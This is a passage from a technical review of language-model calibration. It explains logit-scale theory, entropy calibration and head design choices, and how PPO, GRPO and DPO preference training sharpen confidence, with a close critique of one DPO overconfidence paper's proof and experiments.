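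With the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0, doubling the scale cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 if A is correct, but raises it from 2.17 to 4.02 if B is correct. If B is correct whenever A is not, doubling lowers the average loss only when A is correct more than about 93% of the time. Errors like these limit the scale on new text, but none remain on examples the model has memorised.

Wei and colleagues tracked the average logit norm while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The norm kept rising, both for pictures of the kind the classifier was trained on and for photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes. They also trained the classifier with the logits rescaled to a fixed length. In one pair of examples, ordinary training gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one, while the modified training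 gave 0.66 and 0.14. The default fixed length still allowed near-certain predictions, so a ceiling on confidence can't explain the drop.

The best-known evidence of overconfidence in neural networks comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a small network of an older design had an error rate of 45% and an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network had a lower error rate, 28%, but a higher ECE, 0.165. Text classifiers were also overconfident, with an ECE of 0.080 on newsgroup posts.

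In one training run by Guo and colleagues, calibration worsened while accuracy improved. Late in training, the loss on test images began to rise while the test error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. By then the network had trained on the same images hundreds of times. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The temperature needed to correct the network's confidence on held-out images rose throughout training, which is consistent with the scale of the logits having grown too large.

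Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They say they cannot claim these factors cause the miscalibration. The weight decay result fits the idea that unrestrained weight growth contributes to it.

Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, point out that cross-entropy approaches zero as the correct logit goes to infinity or the others go to minus infinity, and that reaching such values may require ever larger weights. This argument is about the loss and does not rest on measurements of the last layer. The closest measurement in language models is the growth of the logit multipliers in nGPT, which is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

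Hui and colleagues' results also allow a rough check on the role of data. They trained the same type of language model on all of enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text, and on a subset. ECE was 0.093 with the full data and 0.189 with the subset, but the error rate also rose, from 22.5% to 51.4%. ECE was 41% of the error rate with the full data and 37% with the subset. The CIFAR-100 figures show the same pattern. In these comparisons, less data mainly produced more mistakes, and ECE grew roughly in step with them, so the higher ECE is not strong evidence that small datasets cause overconfidence.

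### Where the logit scale settles

The balance between right and wrong predictions gives an exact condition for the logit scale. Multiply all the logits by β and write the average loss over *n* predictions as

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\log\sum_t e^{\beta z_{i,t}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of token *t* in context *i*, and $y_i$ is the token that came next. The derivative of the logarithm is the average logit under the model's own probabilities, so

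$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\sum_t p_\beta(t \mid i)\, z_{i,t} - z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the mean logit of the true token equals the mean expected logit under the model's predicted distribution. Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative is the average variance of the logits under that distribution. This variance is never negative, so the loss has no separate local minima.

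Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 3, 1 and 0. The model then gives A a probability of 0.84 and B 0.11, so the expected logit is 0.84 × 3 + 0.11 × 1, or about 2.65. If A, B and C are correct in 70%, 20% and 10% of such cases, the mean logit of the correct token is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The expected logit is higher than this, so reducing the scale β of the logits lowers the loss. The two averages are equal at β ≈ 0.64, where A has a probability of 0.70.

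Mattei and Loureiro also prove that exactly one finite scale β minimises the loss if the top prediction is wrong even once in the data. If every prediction is right, the loss keeps falling as β grows (leaving aside the trivial case where all the logits are tied). The second case applies to a network that has memorised a small training set. It never applies to a language model making a single pass over new text, because many contexts have several good continuations and the model cannot always rank the right one highest.

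The condition applies to the output head because the gain can include the factor β, which lets ordinary training adjust the logit scale by itself. If training has converged on fresh text and weight decay has little effect on the gain, the scale should be right on average over that text. A global scale error is therefore an unlikely explanation for overconfidence in a base model. It is more plausible in a post-trained model, because the last updates came from different data or a different objective.

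A model can be miscalibrated even when the average scale of its logits is correct. Suppose a model answers two equally large groups of two-option questions, with logit margins of 1 and 3, so its confidences are 0.73 and 0.95. If its accuracies are 0.88 and 0.90, the mean true logit and the mean expected logit are both about 1.79, so multiplying all the logits by a common factor cannot reduce the loss. Yet the model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, and its ECE is 0.10. Different kinds of text can produce the same problem, since the scale that suits all the tokens in a corpus may be too high for the answers to factual questions.

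### Local optimality

Training can adjust more than the average logit scale. Błasiok and colleagues consider corrections that depend only on a model's confidence, and they show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce its average loss.

The proof uses the fact that a proper loss is lowest at the true frequency. If answers given 0.7 are right 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. If they are right 70% of the time, replacing 0.7 with any other value raises it. A calibrated model can still be far from the best possible predictor, like the earlier one that gave every answer a confidence of 0.67.

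Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and they can't apply every imaginable correction, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with approximate quantities. It covers predictions with two possible outcomes. For cross-entropy, they allow corrections that add to each logit an amount of at most 4 in either direction, varying smoothly with the logit. The gap *G* is the most that such a correction could reduce the loss. They compare it with a smooth calibration error *E*, which measures the mismatch between logits and outcomes without sorting answers into bins, and prove that

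$$2E^2 \le G \le 4E$$

If no smooth correction could reduce the loss by more than 0.02, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. If a model is badly calibrated, a smooth correction could always reduce its loss.

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee local optimality. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a model whose logit is a straight-line function of its input. In their example, one class is spread evenly over inputs from −3 to 1 and the other over inputs from −1 to 3. The classes are equally likely where they overlap, and only one is possible outside the overlap. The best straight-line logit gives the second class a probability of about 0.8 near an input of 1, but the true probability is 0.5 just below that point and 1 just above it. The model is therefore overconfident inside the overlap and underconfident outside it. A smoothly curved logit would reduce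 the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce one.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a deep network is flexible enough that one more layer, or further training, could often correct its output probabilities, so a network that still needed correcting would not have finished training. They call this explanation informal. In a language model, the head's gain can scale all the logits by a common factor, but earlier layers would have to supply a correction that varies with confidence. The final-layer entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found might do this, since they change the logit scale for each input.

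Training enforces local optimality only on the training data, but calibration requires it on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were overconfident, while networks trained on very large datasets often are not. It may also help explain the conflicting results on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses cross-entropy, so a model that has seen enough fresh examples should stay calibrated on similar ones. High-confidence errors increased fourfold after SFT in the Tülu 3 sequence, which doesn't refute this, because the factual questions may differ from the SFT examples and the training may have repeated its data. The increase does show that a proper loss is not enough to keep a model calibrated on whatever questions researchers use to test it.

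### From tokens to meanings

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem concerns a single prediction, but an answer can contain many tokens and be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory to the meaning of a whole answer, where the confidence in a meaning is the total probability of all the strings that express it.

Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that mean "Paris", but across all questions with this confidence its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every "Paris" string by about 0.64 and renormalising would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the average loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type lowers the loss.

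A language model can apply such a correction only one token at a time. If $e^\tau$ is the factor for the top meaning, the corrected probability of a next token *t* is proportional to

$$p(t)\,\bigl[1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

where *g*(*t*) is the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning after *t*. With a factor of 0.64, an opening "Paris" that always leads to a Paris answer gets a weight of 0.64. An opening "The" that leads to one 70% of the time gets 0.75, and an opening "Rome" that never does gets 1. To make the correction, the model must therefore be able to predict at each point where its answer is heading.

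Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated on meanings when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They fully prove only that calibration is equivalent to local optimality. They also show that a small circuit can compute the correction if it has access to *g*. They assume that training finds corrections that are easy to learn, which earlier theory partly supports.

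They tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They estimated the model's confidence from 50 responses to each question, sampled at temperature 1.

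Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they gave short answers or full sentences. Their calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, however, larger base models were better calibrated. The difference may be because small models have more trouble with lettered options than with open questions.

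Post-trained models were often overconfident. Training with rewards or preference losses instead of a proper loss removes the theoretical guarantee of calibration, but the theory doesn't predict whether a model will become overconfident or underconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning disturbed calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on the mathematics questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. The theory's explanation is that the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer the mathematics questions immediately, so the subject alone can't explain the underconfidence.

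To test this more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on modules to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, using five Qwen2.5 base models and the three response styles on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence comes from one model family and one question set. Reasoning also changes more than how predictable the answer is, so it could affect both the add-on's accuracy and the model's calibration in other ways.

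### Unusual text and later stages of training

The theory predicts calibration on text like the training data, but does not guarantee it for every subset of that text. Suppose that a base model gives certain factual answers a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time. Correcting this would reduce the loss by about 0.02 at each of those tokens. If they make up one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by about two millionths, so the training signal for this correction is weak. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that to predict calibration on a particular question set, they have to assume local optimality on that set. They consider this plausible when the set is a reasonably large part of the training distribution.

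Calibration can also change during training while the objective stays the same. *Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) reports that GPT-2 models trained from several random starting points all began cautious and relatively well calibrated, then became more confident while their calibration worsened, especially on data unlike the training data. Good calibration is partly easier to achieve early on, because a model that knows little and spreads its probability widely makes few confident errors. The later decline matters more because it shows that next-token training need not improve calibration steadily, even without post-training.

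### Errors in long generations

Mattei and Loureiro also express the scale condition in terms of entropy, the average negative log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. At the best scale, the model's average entropy equals its average loss on real text. If the average entropy is lower than the average loss, the model is overconfident.

This equality applies when the model reads human text. During generation it reads its own output, which may drift away from anything in the training data. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy over generated text equals its log loss on human text:

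$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ is that of human writers. A model can meet the scale condition at every step on human text and still fail this condition, because small errors feed into later steps. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier bound on this effect. If the model is within ε of the true distribution (measured by KL divergence, the extra log loss), its entropy at step *t* can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(ε*t*). With ε = 0.01, the bound allows a difference of 0.11 at the first step and about 2 at step 400.

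Cao and colleagues compared the log loss on human text with the entropy of generated text in base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions from 128 tokens of human text. The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the texts went on, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. The base models therefore became less confident over long generations, the opposite of the overconfidence seen in post-trained models.

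Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on ordinary text. Calibration error fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the articles and stories, and to the power −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would require a model ten billion times as large.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which generation goes wrong as soon as it produces a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, the chance of producing such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens *m* as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data reduces the chance by 90%. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, and at α = 1.1 the same increase reduces it by less than half. The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but three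 datasets are too few to confirm the relationship.

Lowering the temperature below 1 reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning did the same and left the largest models with too little entropy. Part of the sharpening in post-trained models may therefore compensate for a weakness of base models, which tend to lose coherence in long texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be, but the procedure requires too much computation to be practical.

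No single logit scale for the output head is right for every purpose. The scale that gives the best next-token predictions on human text can be too low for generating a thousand tokens, even with the same head weights.

### Limits and design choices in the head

Even with a perfect logit scale, the head cannot produce every set of distributions. Each logit is a dot product with the hidden state, a vector of *d* numbers, so a table of logits for any number of contexts has a rank of at most *d*. Subtracting each context's normalising constant to obtain log-probabilities can add one to the rank. For GPT-2 Small the limit is 769, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, matters when the true distributions vary in more independent ways than the hidden state can represent.

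The bottleneck in the output head can make a model underconfident or overconfident, as a small example without the normalisation shows. Suppose the hidden state is one number *h*, and three tokens have unembedding weights of −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are −*h*, 0 and *h*, so the middle token can never be the most likely. If the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the model that minimises cross-entropy gives its top token a probability of 0.38, although that token is correct 50% of the time. If the frequencies are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, it gives its top token 0.58, although that token is correct only 45% of the time. The bottleneck is therefore not a general explanation for probabilities that are too high.

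Developers can also restrain the logits during training. The z-loss adds a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$\lambda\left(\log\sum_t e^{z_t}\right)^2$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the z-loss penalty. Cross-entropy ignores a constant added to all the logits, so without the penalty their overall level can drift. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, the logarithm of the softmax denominator is 3.17. Subtracting 3.17 from each logit reduces the penalty to zero and leaves every probability unchanged. The z-loss can therefore control the level of the logits without reducing the margins between them or making the model less confident, provided the head can shift all the logits together.

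Logit capping acts on the margins as well. A common form replaces each final logit *z* with

$$z' = c\,\tanh(z/c)$$

which keeps it between −*c* and *c*. The order of the tokens does not change, but the cap compresses large logits more than small ones. With *c* = 30, the logits 3, 1 and 0 barely move. Logits of 30 and 25 become 22.8 and 20.5, and if no other token matters, the leader's probability falls from 0.993 to 0.915. Unlike a change of temperature, the effect depends on the level of the logits: the same margin of 5 between logits of 5 and 0 would stay almost intact.

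A cap of 30 on the logits still allows them to differ by nearly 60, which is enough for a probability that rounds to 1. Keeping every probability below 0.95 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require a cap of about 6.9, which would also prevent the model from being confident where confidence is justified, as in the second half of a familiar name. With a looser cap, training can offset much of the compression by making the original logits larger, so the formula alone doesn't determine how capping affects calibration.

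## Preference and reward training: theory and training experiments

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Preference and reward training use other objectives, and the simplest, a reward for each correct answer, is highest when the model is certain. This is a good reason to expect sharper probabilities after post-training, but it gives much less indication of which part of the network produces them.

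### Why a reward for correct answers favours certainty

Suppose there is a group of questions that a model can't tell apart. It answers each of them with either A, which is right for 60% of the questions, or B, which is right for the other 40%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

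The average reward increases linearly with *q*, so it is highest at *q* = 1. A model with *q* = 0.6 is calibrated and gets an average reward of 0.52. A model with *q* = 1 gets 0.60, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.40.

The higher reward is a real gain, because sampled answers are right more often. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its answer is A either way and the reward does not increase. The harm comes only when someone reads *q* as a probability of being correct, and only on questions the model has not learned to tell apart, since certainty is justified on the others.

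Two common algorithms for this kind of training are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both raise the probability of tokens in answers that score better than expected and lower it for tokens in answers that score worse. An answer's advantage is its score minus the expected score. *Know When You're Wrong* argues that repeated updates push a token's probability close to 1 even when its advantage is small. In the example, the average advantage of A is 0.2(1 − *q*), which shrinks as *q* rises but stays positive until *q* reaches 1.

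Both algorithms also limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. This slows the sharpening but doesn't change where it ends. If each round can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a probability of 0.1 can still reach 0.62 after ten rounds.

Whether the growth is exponential, as the paper also describes it, depends on the update rule. Under plain gradient ascent on the logits, the margin between A and B grows at a rate proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), so growth slows sharply near certainty. A training run of ordinary length may therefore stop well short of the theoretical optimum.

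### The optimum with a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model's distribution over responses, *r* is the reward, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses. In this section β is the weight of the penalty, not a factor on the logits. The optimum is

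$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π*). The last term is zero only when π equals π*.

In the example, A and B have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. If the reference model is calibrated, it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the odds for A start at 1.5. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by $e^4$, or about 55.

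| Weight of the penalty, β | Probability of A | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 59.8% |

The penalty keeps the model from complete certainty, but only a heavy penalty keeps it near calibration.

The formula adds the reward difference divided by β to the log-odds between two answers, whereas a larger logit scale would multiply the log-odds. The two effects can still look similar in the output probabilities. With β = 0.1, two options, a calibrated reference model and a reward for correctness, the log-odds grow by a factor of 5.9 when the reference probability is 0.6 and by 4.6 when it is 0.9, which would resemble the effect of a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that one temperature largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models is therefore compatible with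 the objective affecting every answer separately, and doesn't show that the output head is responsible.

### DPO's margin has no finite optimum

DPO uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. DPO assumes that the probability of someone preferring one response to another is σ(reward difference), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + $e^{-u}$). For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

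$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The preference margin Δ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred response, relative to the rejected one. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The effect weakens quickly as the margin grows, with the factor σ(−βΔ) falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when βΔ = 2 and 0.007 when βΔ = 5. But the factor never reaches zero, so if the same response is always preferred, no finite margin minimizes the loss for that pair, even with a heavier penalty weight.

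When annotators disagree, the optimal margin is finite. If they prefer one response 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.6, which gives a margin of Δ = 4.05 at β = 0.1. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the trained model would then choose the more popular one 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60:40 split only at β = 1. Preference datasets often record a single judgment per pair, so there is no disagreement within a pair to limit the margin, although conflicts between different pairs still can.

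According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which optimising for preferences makes a model ignore alternatives that may be correct. The arithmetic above shows one way this can happen even when the preference data contain the disagreement.

The margin Δ can grow without the preferred response becoming more likely. If the preferred response's probability halves while the rejected response becomes a hundred times less likely, Δ still rises by 3.9, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Because the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the two probabilities, it need not push the model towards overconfidence in preferred outputs, although *Know When You're Wrong* argues that it must. Nakkiran and colleagues draw the weaker, safer conclusion that objectives of this kind remove the guarantee of calibration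 without determining whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident.

### From whole responses to the first token

Huang and colleagues use the derivative to prove a stronger claim about facts that the reference model doesn't know. In their theorem, DPO drives the logit margin at the first token to infinity "by scaling final unembedding logits". If this were right, the cause of overconfidence would be in the output head or very close to it.

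The proof, in the paper's Appendix E, starts from the negative derivative, which sends Δ to infinity. It then assumes that both responses are about equally likely under the reference model, so that Δ is close to log π($y_w$) − log π($y_l$). The last step is that the gap between the top two logits at the first token must therefore also go to infinity. The paper gives no argument for this step, and it doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

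For a counterexample, let both responses be single tokens, A preferred and B rejected, and let a third token C be as likely as A. With logits of 1, 0 and 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If only the logit of B falls without limit, Δ goes to infinity, but A and C remain tied and neither probability exceeds 0.5.

Gradient descent would probably not take this exact route. If training could set the three logits directly, the gradients in the same appendix would combine to raise A and lower B by equal amounts, leaving C unchanged. A would then pull away from C and the gap would grow without limit, as in the theorem. (If C had started 2 logits ahead, the gap would first shrink to zero.) So the conclusion holds in the special case where answers are one token long and training can change each logit independently.

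Most real preference pairs consist of long responses, and Δ sums the changes over all their tokens. For a pair of 200-token responses, Δ reaches 10 if each token in the preferred response gains 0.025 in log-probability and each token in the rejected response loses 0.025. If both responses begin with the same word, the first token contributes nothing to Δ.

The paper's measurements show that the two margins are only loosely connected. In one epoch (one pass over the training pairs) on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences judged by AI, the preference margin peaked at 36.7, while the average first-token margin on factual questions rose from 3.6 to 3.9. Some gap is expected, because the first figure is a peak on training pairs and the second is an average on other questions, but the peak is more than 100 times the 0.3 rise.

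The argument also doesn't depend on the reference model's ignorance. The derivative is negative for known facts too, so the argument can't explain why wrong answers in particular become confident. The appendix assumes near-maximal entropy on unknown facts, and the maximum for Mistral-7B's vocabulary is 10.4 nats, but the average first-token entropy before DPO was 0.91 nats. That average covers familiar subjects as well as obscure ones, so entropy could be much higher on some questions, but the paper doesn't report any such values.

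In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. In another passage in the appendix, Huang and colleagues say that DPO multiplies this term by an "external accelerator", β σ(−βΔ). With β = 0.1, however, the multiplier starts at 0.05 and only gets smaller, so DPO's gradient on tokens in the preferred response is smaller than SFT's.

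Training against the rejected response is a more plausible cause of sharpening. When training lowers the logit of a rejected token, the same gradient formula raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third is rejected, the first token's logit rises twice as fast as the second's, so the gap between them widens whether or not the first token is correct. Training on preferred tokens can offset this, because raising the logit of a token that isn't the most likely one narrows the gap. Which effect is larger depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

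### Does DPO scale the head?

The gradients on the logits don't determine which weights change. Training could lengthen the rows of the unembedding matrix, raise the gain, or leave the head almost untouched and change the hidden state in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues don't compare the head's weights before and after DPO or swap heads between the two models.

Their results do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that training changes only the scale of the logits. The models in these tests always wrote their most likely token, so changing only the scale, even by different amounts for different inputs, would not have affected any answer or the accuracy. But accuracy fell by almost five percentage points after ten epochs of DPO, so training must have changed the ranking of the tokens, whether or not it also changed the scale.

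A second result comes from SimPO, a variant of preference training that uses no reference model. After one epoch, the average first-token margin had risen from 3.61 to 3.80 and the entropy from 0.91 to 0.99. Raising the logit scale lowers the entropy of every non-uniform distribution, so the changes under SimPO can't have been only an increase in scale.

### Ten epochs on the same preferences

In their main training experiment, Huang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and ran DPO on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs. They tested the model on the same 22,267 factual questions they had used to compare released models. Under the theory, the margins should keep growing when training repeats a small set of pairs, and Huang and colleagues call this run a stress test.

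They compared the standard loss with one that has a ceiling on the preference margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bounded}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H_{\text{ref}}/\log|V|}$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With the paper's main settings of $M_0$ = 3.8 and γ = 1, a prompt with an entropy of 0.91 has a ceiling of about 3.5, and prompts with higher entropy have lower ceilings. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the pair no longer affects the weights. At that point the standard loss would still update the weights at about 6% of its initial strength, and these updates can add up over ten epochs.

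Each cell gives the standard loss first and the bounded loss second.

| Epoch | First-token margin | High-confidence errors | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 / 3.60 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 0.282 / 0.279 | 47.6% / 47.6% |
| 3 | 3.92 / 3.71 | 1,890 / 1,612 | 0.324 / 0.291 | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| 5 | 4.12 / 3.74 | 2,045 / 1,610 | 0.354 / 0.298 | 45.8% / 47.5% |
| 8 | 4.38 / 3.78 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 0.391 / 0.332 | 43.8% / 47.6% |
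| 10 | 4.51 / 3.77 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 0.410 / 0.363 | 42.9% / 47.6% |

Under the standard loss, the margin rose at every checkpoint, from 3.61 to 4.51. The bounded loss kept the margin below 3.8 and produced fewer high-confidence errors throughout. The reduction in these errors was largest at epoch 8, at 35.3%, and was 30.7% at epoch 10.

This is good evidence that limiting preference training limits high-confidence errors. It's less clear that the ceiling itself is responsible. By epoch 10, the standard run had made 657 more errors than the bounded run, but stopping it after one epoch would have avoided 507 of them. The standard run also damaged the model more generally, lowering its MMLU score from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the bounded model's score didn't change.

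ECE rose under the bounded loss too, from 0.279 to 0.363, although accuracy and the first-token margin barely changed after the first few epochs. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, both models had an average confidence of 0.839 at epoch 10, and the bounded model's lower ECE would be entirely due to its higher accuracy. With the ceiling, fewer confidences were above 0.95 but the average was just as high, so the first-token margin can't fully explain this model's confidence.

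The starting values in the first row above don't match other tables in the paper, which give a margin of 3.61 and an ECE of 0.357 for the model before DPO, and about 3.9 and 0.38 after one epoch of the standard loss. If the other tables are right, average confidence was already about 0.835 before training, and nearly all of the later rise in ECE under the standard loss came from lost accuracy. If the first row is right, higher confidence explains about two thirds of the rise. The count of high-confidence errors, which rose from 1,615 before DPO to a peak of 2,409, is less ambiguous.

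The ceiling also doesn't act directly on the first-token margin, although their values are similar. In a pilot on 2,000 questions with γ = 1, ceilings $M_0$ of 2, 3 and 4 gave first-token margins of 3.32, 3.34 and 3.36. The margin was 3.25 before training and 3.58 after standard DPO. All three ceilings therefore removed most of the increase, and doubling the ceiling from 2 to 4 raised the margin by only 0.04.

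### Variations on the experiment

As the theory predicts, the first-token margin was larger when the penalty weight, β, was lower. After one epoch of standard DPO, the margin was 3.79 with β = 0.2, 3.90 with β = 0.1 and 4.07 with β = 0.05. High-confidence errors also rose as β fell, from 1,595 to 1,630 and 1,701. With β = 0.2, there were slightly fewer of these errors than before training, even though the margin and the ECE had both increased.

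This pattern did not hold with different preference data. Huang and colleagues repeated the one-epoch run on 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues with human preference judgments collected by Anthropic. The first-token margin was smaller than with UltraFeedback (3.67 versus 3.90), but the model made more high-confidence errors (1,718 versus 1,630). The average margin therefore does not reliably predict the number of high-confidence errors, because that number depends on which questions get the large margins.

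In Qwen3-8B, which served as a control, DPO did not cause runaway margins, and the average first-token margin stayed at about 2.2. The bounded loss did not help in this model and produced 3.4% more high-confidence errors than the standard loss. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial entropy of 1.65. That explanation fits badly with their theorem, under which margins should diverge precisely where the reference model is uncertain. A LLaMA model trained with SFT had an entropy of about 1.5 after one epoch of DPO. A second epoch raised its margin slightly, from 1.77 to 1.86, and its high-confidence errors rose from 102 to 132.

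DPO may mostly amplify an existing lead. Mistral-7B-Instruct began with a large margin and low entropy, and it sharpened most. Three models with different histories aren't enough to establish this, and the Qwen result is reported only in a short statement, without a table. The Qwen result is still the most useful one for judging the theory, because the same loss produced a different outcome. We can't predict how far a model will move in a practical amount of training just from knowing that the gradient always points towards larger margins.

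### Supervised fine-tuning against GRPO and DPO

*Know When You're Wrong* compares the objectives more directly. It started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through GRPO, and used SFT, GRPO and DPO to train separate versions on the same data from seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the valid labels. For school mathematics and two forms of TriviaQA, the model first wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

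SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the confidences less reliable. The experiments held the starting model and data fixed, so this difference is much easier to attribute to the training objective than a difference between two released models would be.

However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including the self-evaluation questions. SFT on "Yes" and "No" labels trains the model to classify its own answers as correct or incorrect, with a proper loss and on the kind of question used in the test. Theory predicts good calibration in that case. The experiment shows that a further round of SFT can restore calibration on the tasks it covers, but not that ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated conversations would have preserved it.

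The choice of training answers strongly affected accuracy. For the mathematics and TriviaQA tasks, the researchers used the model's own correct answers, including its reasoning, as SFT data. Training on the model's own solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. The lower ECE therefore didn't require a loss of accuracy on GSM8K.

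The starting models in this study were miscalibrated. Their confidence fell towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one where accuracy passed a certain level. Too large a logit scale would produce this pattern on a yes-or-no question, since it pushes every probability away from 0.5. Multiplying the logits by 2.5, for example, turns 0.6 into 0.73 and 0.4 into 0.27. The model is then overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones. An objective that sharpens each answer separately could produce the same curve, so this again does not show where in the model the miscalibration arises.

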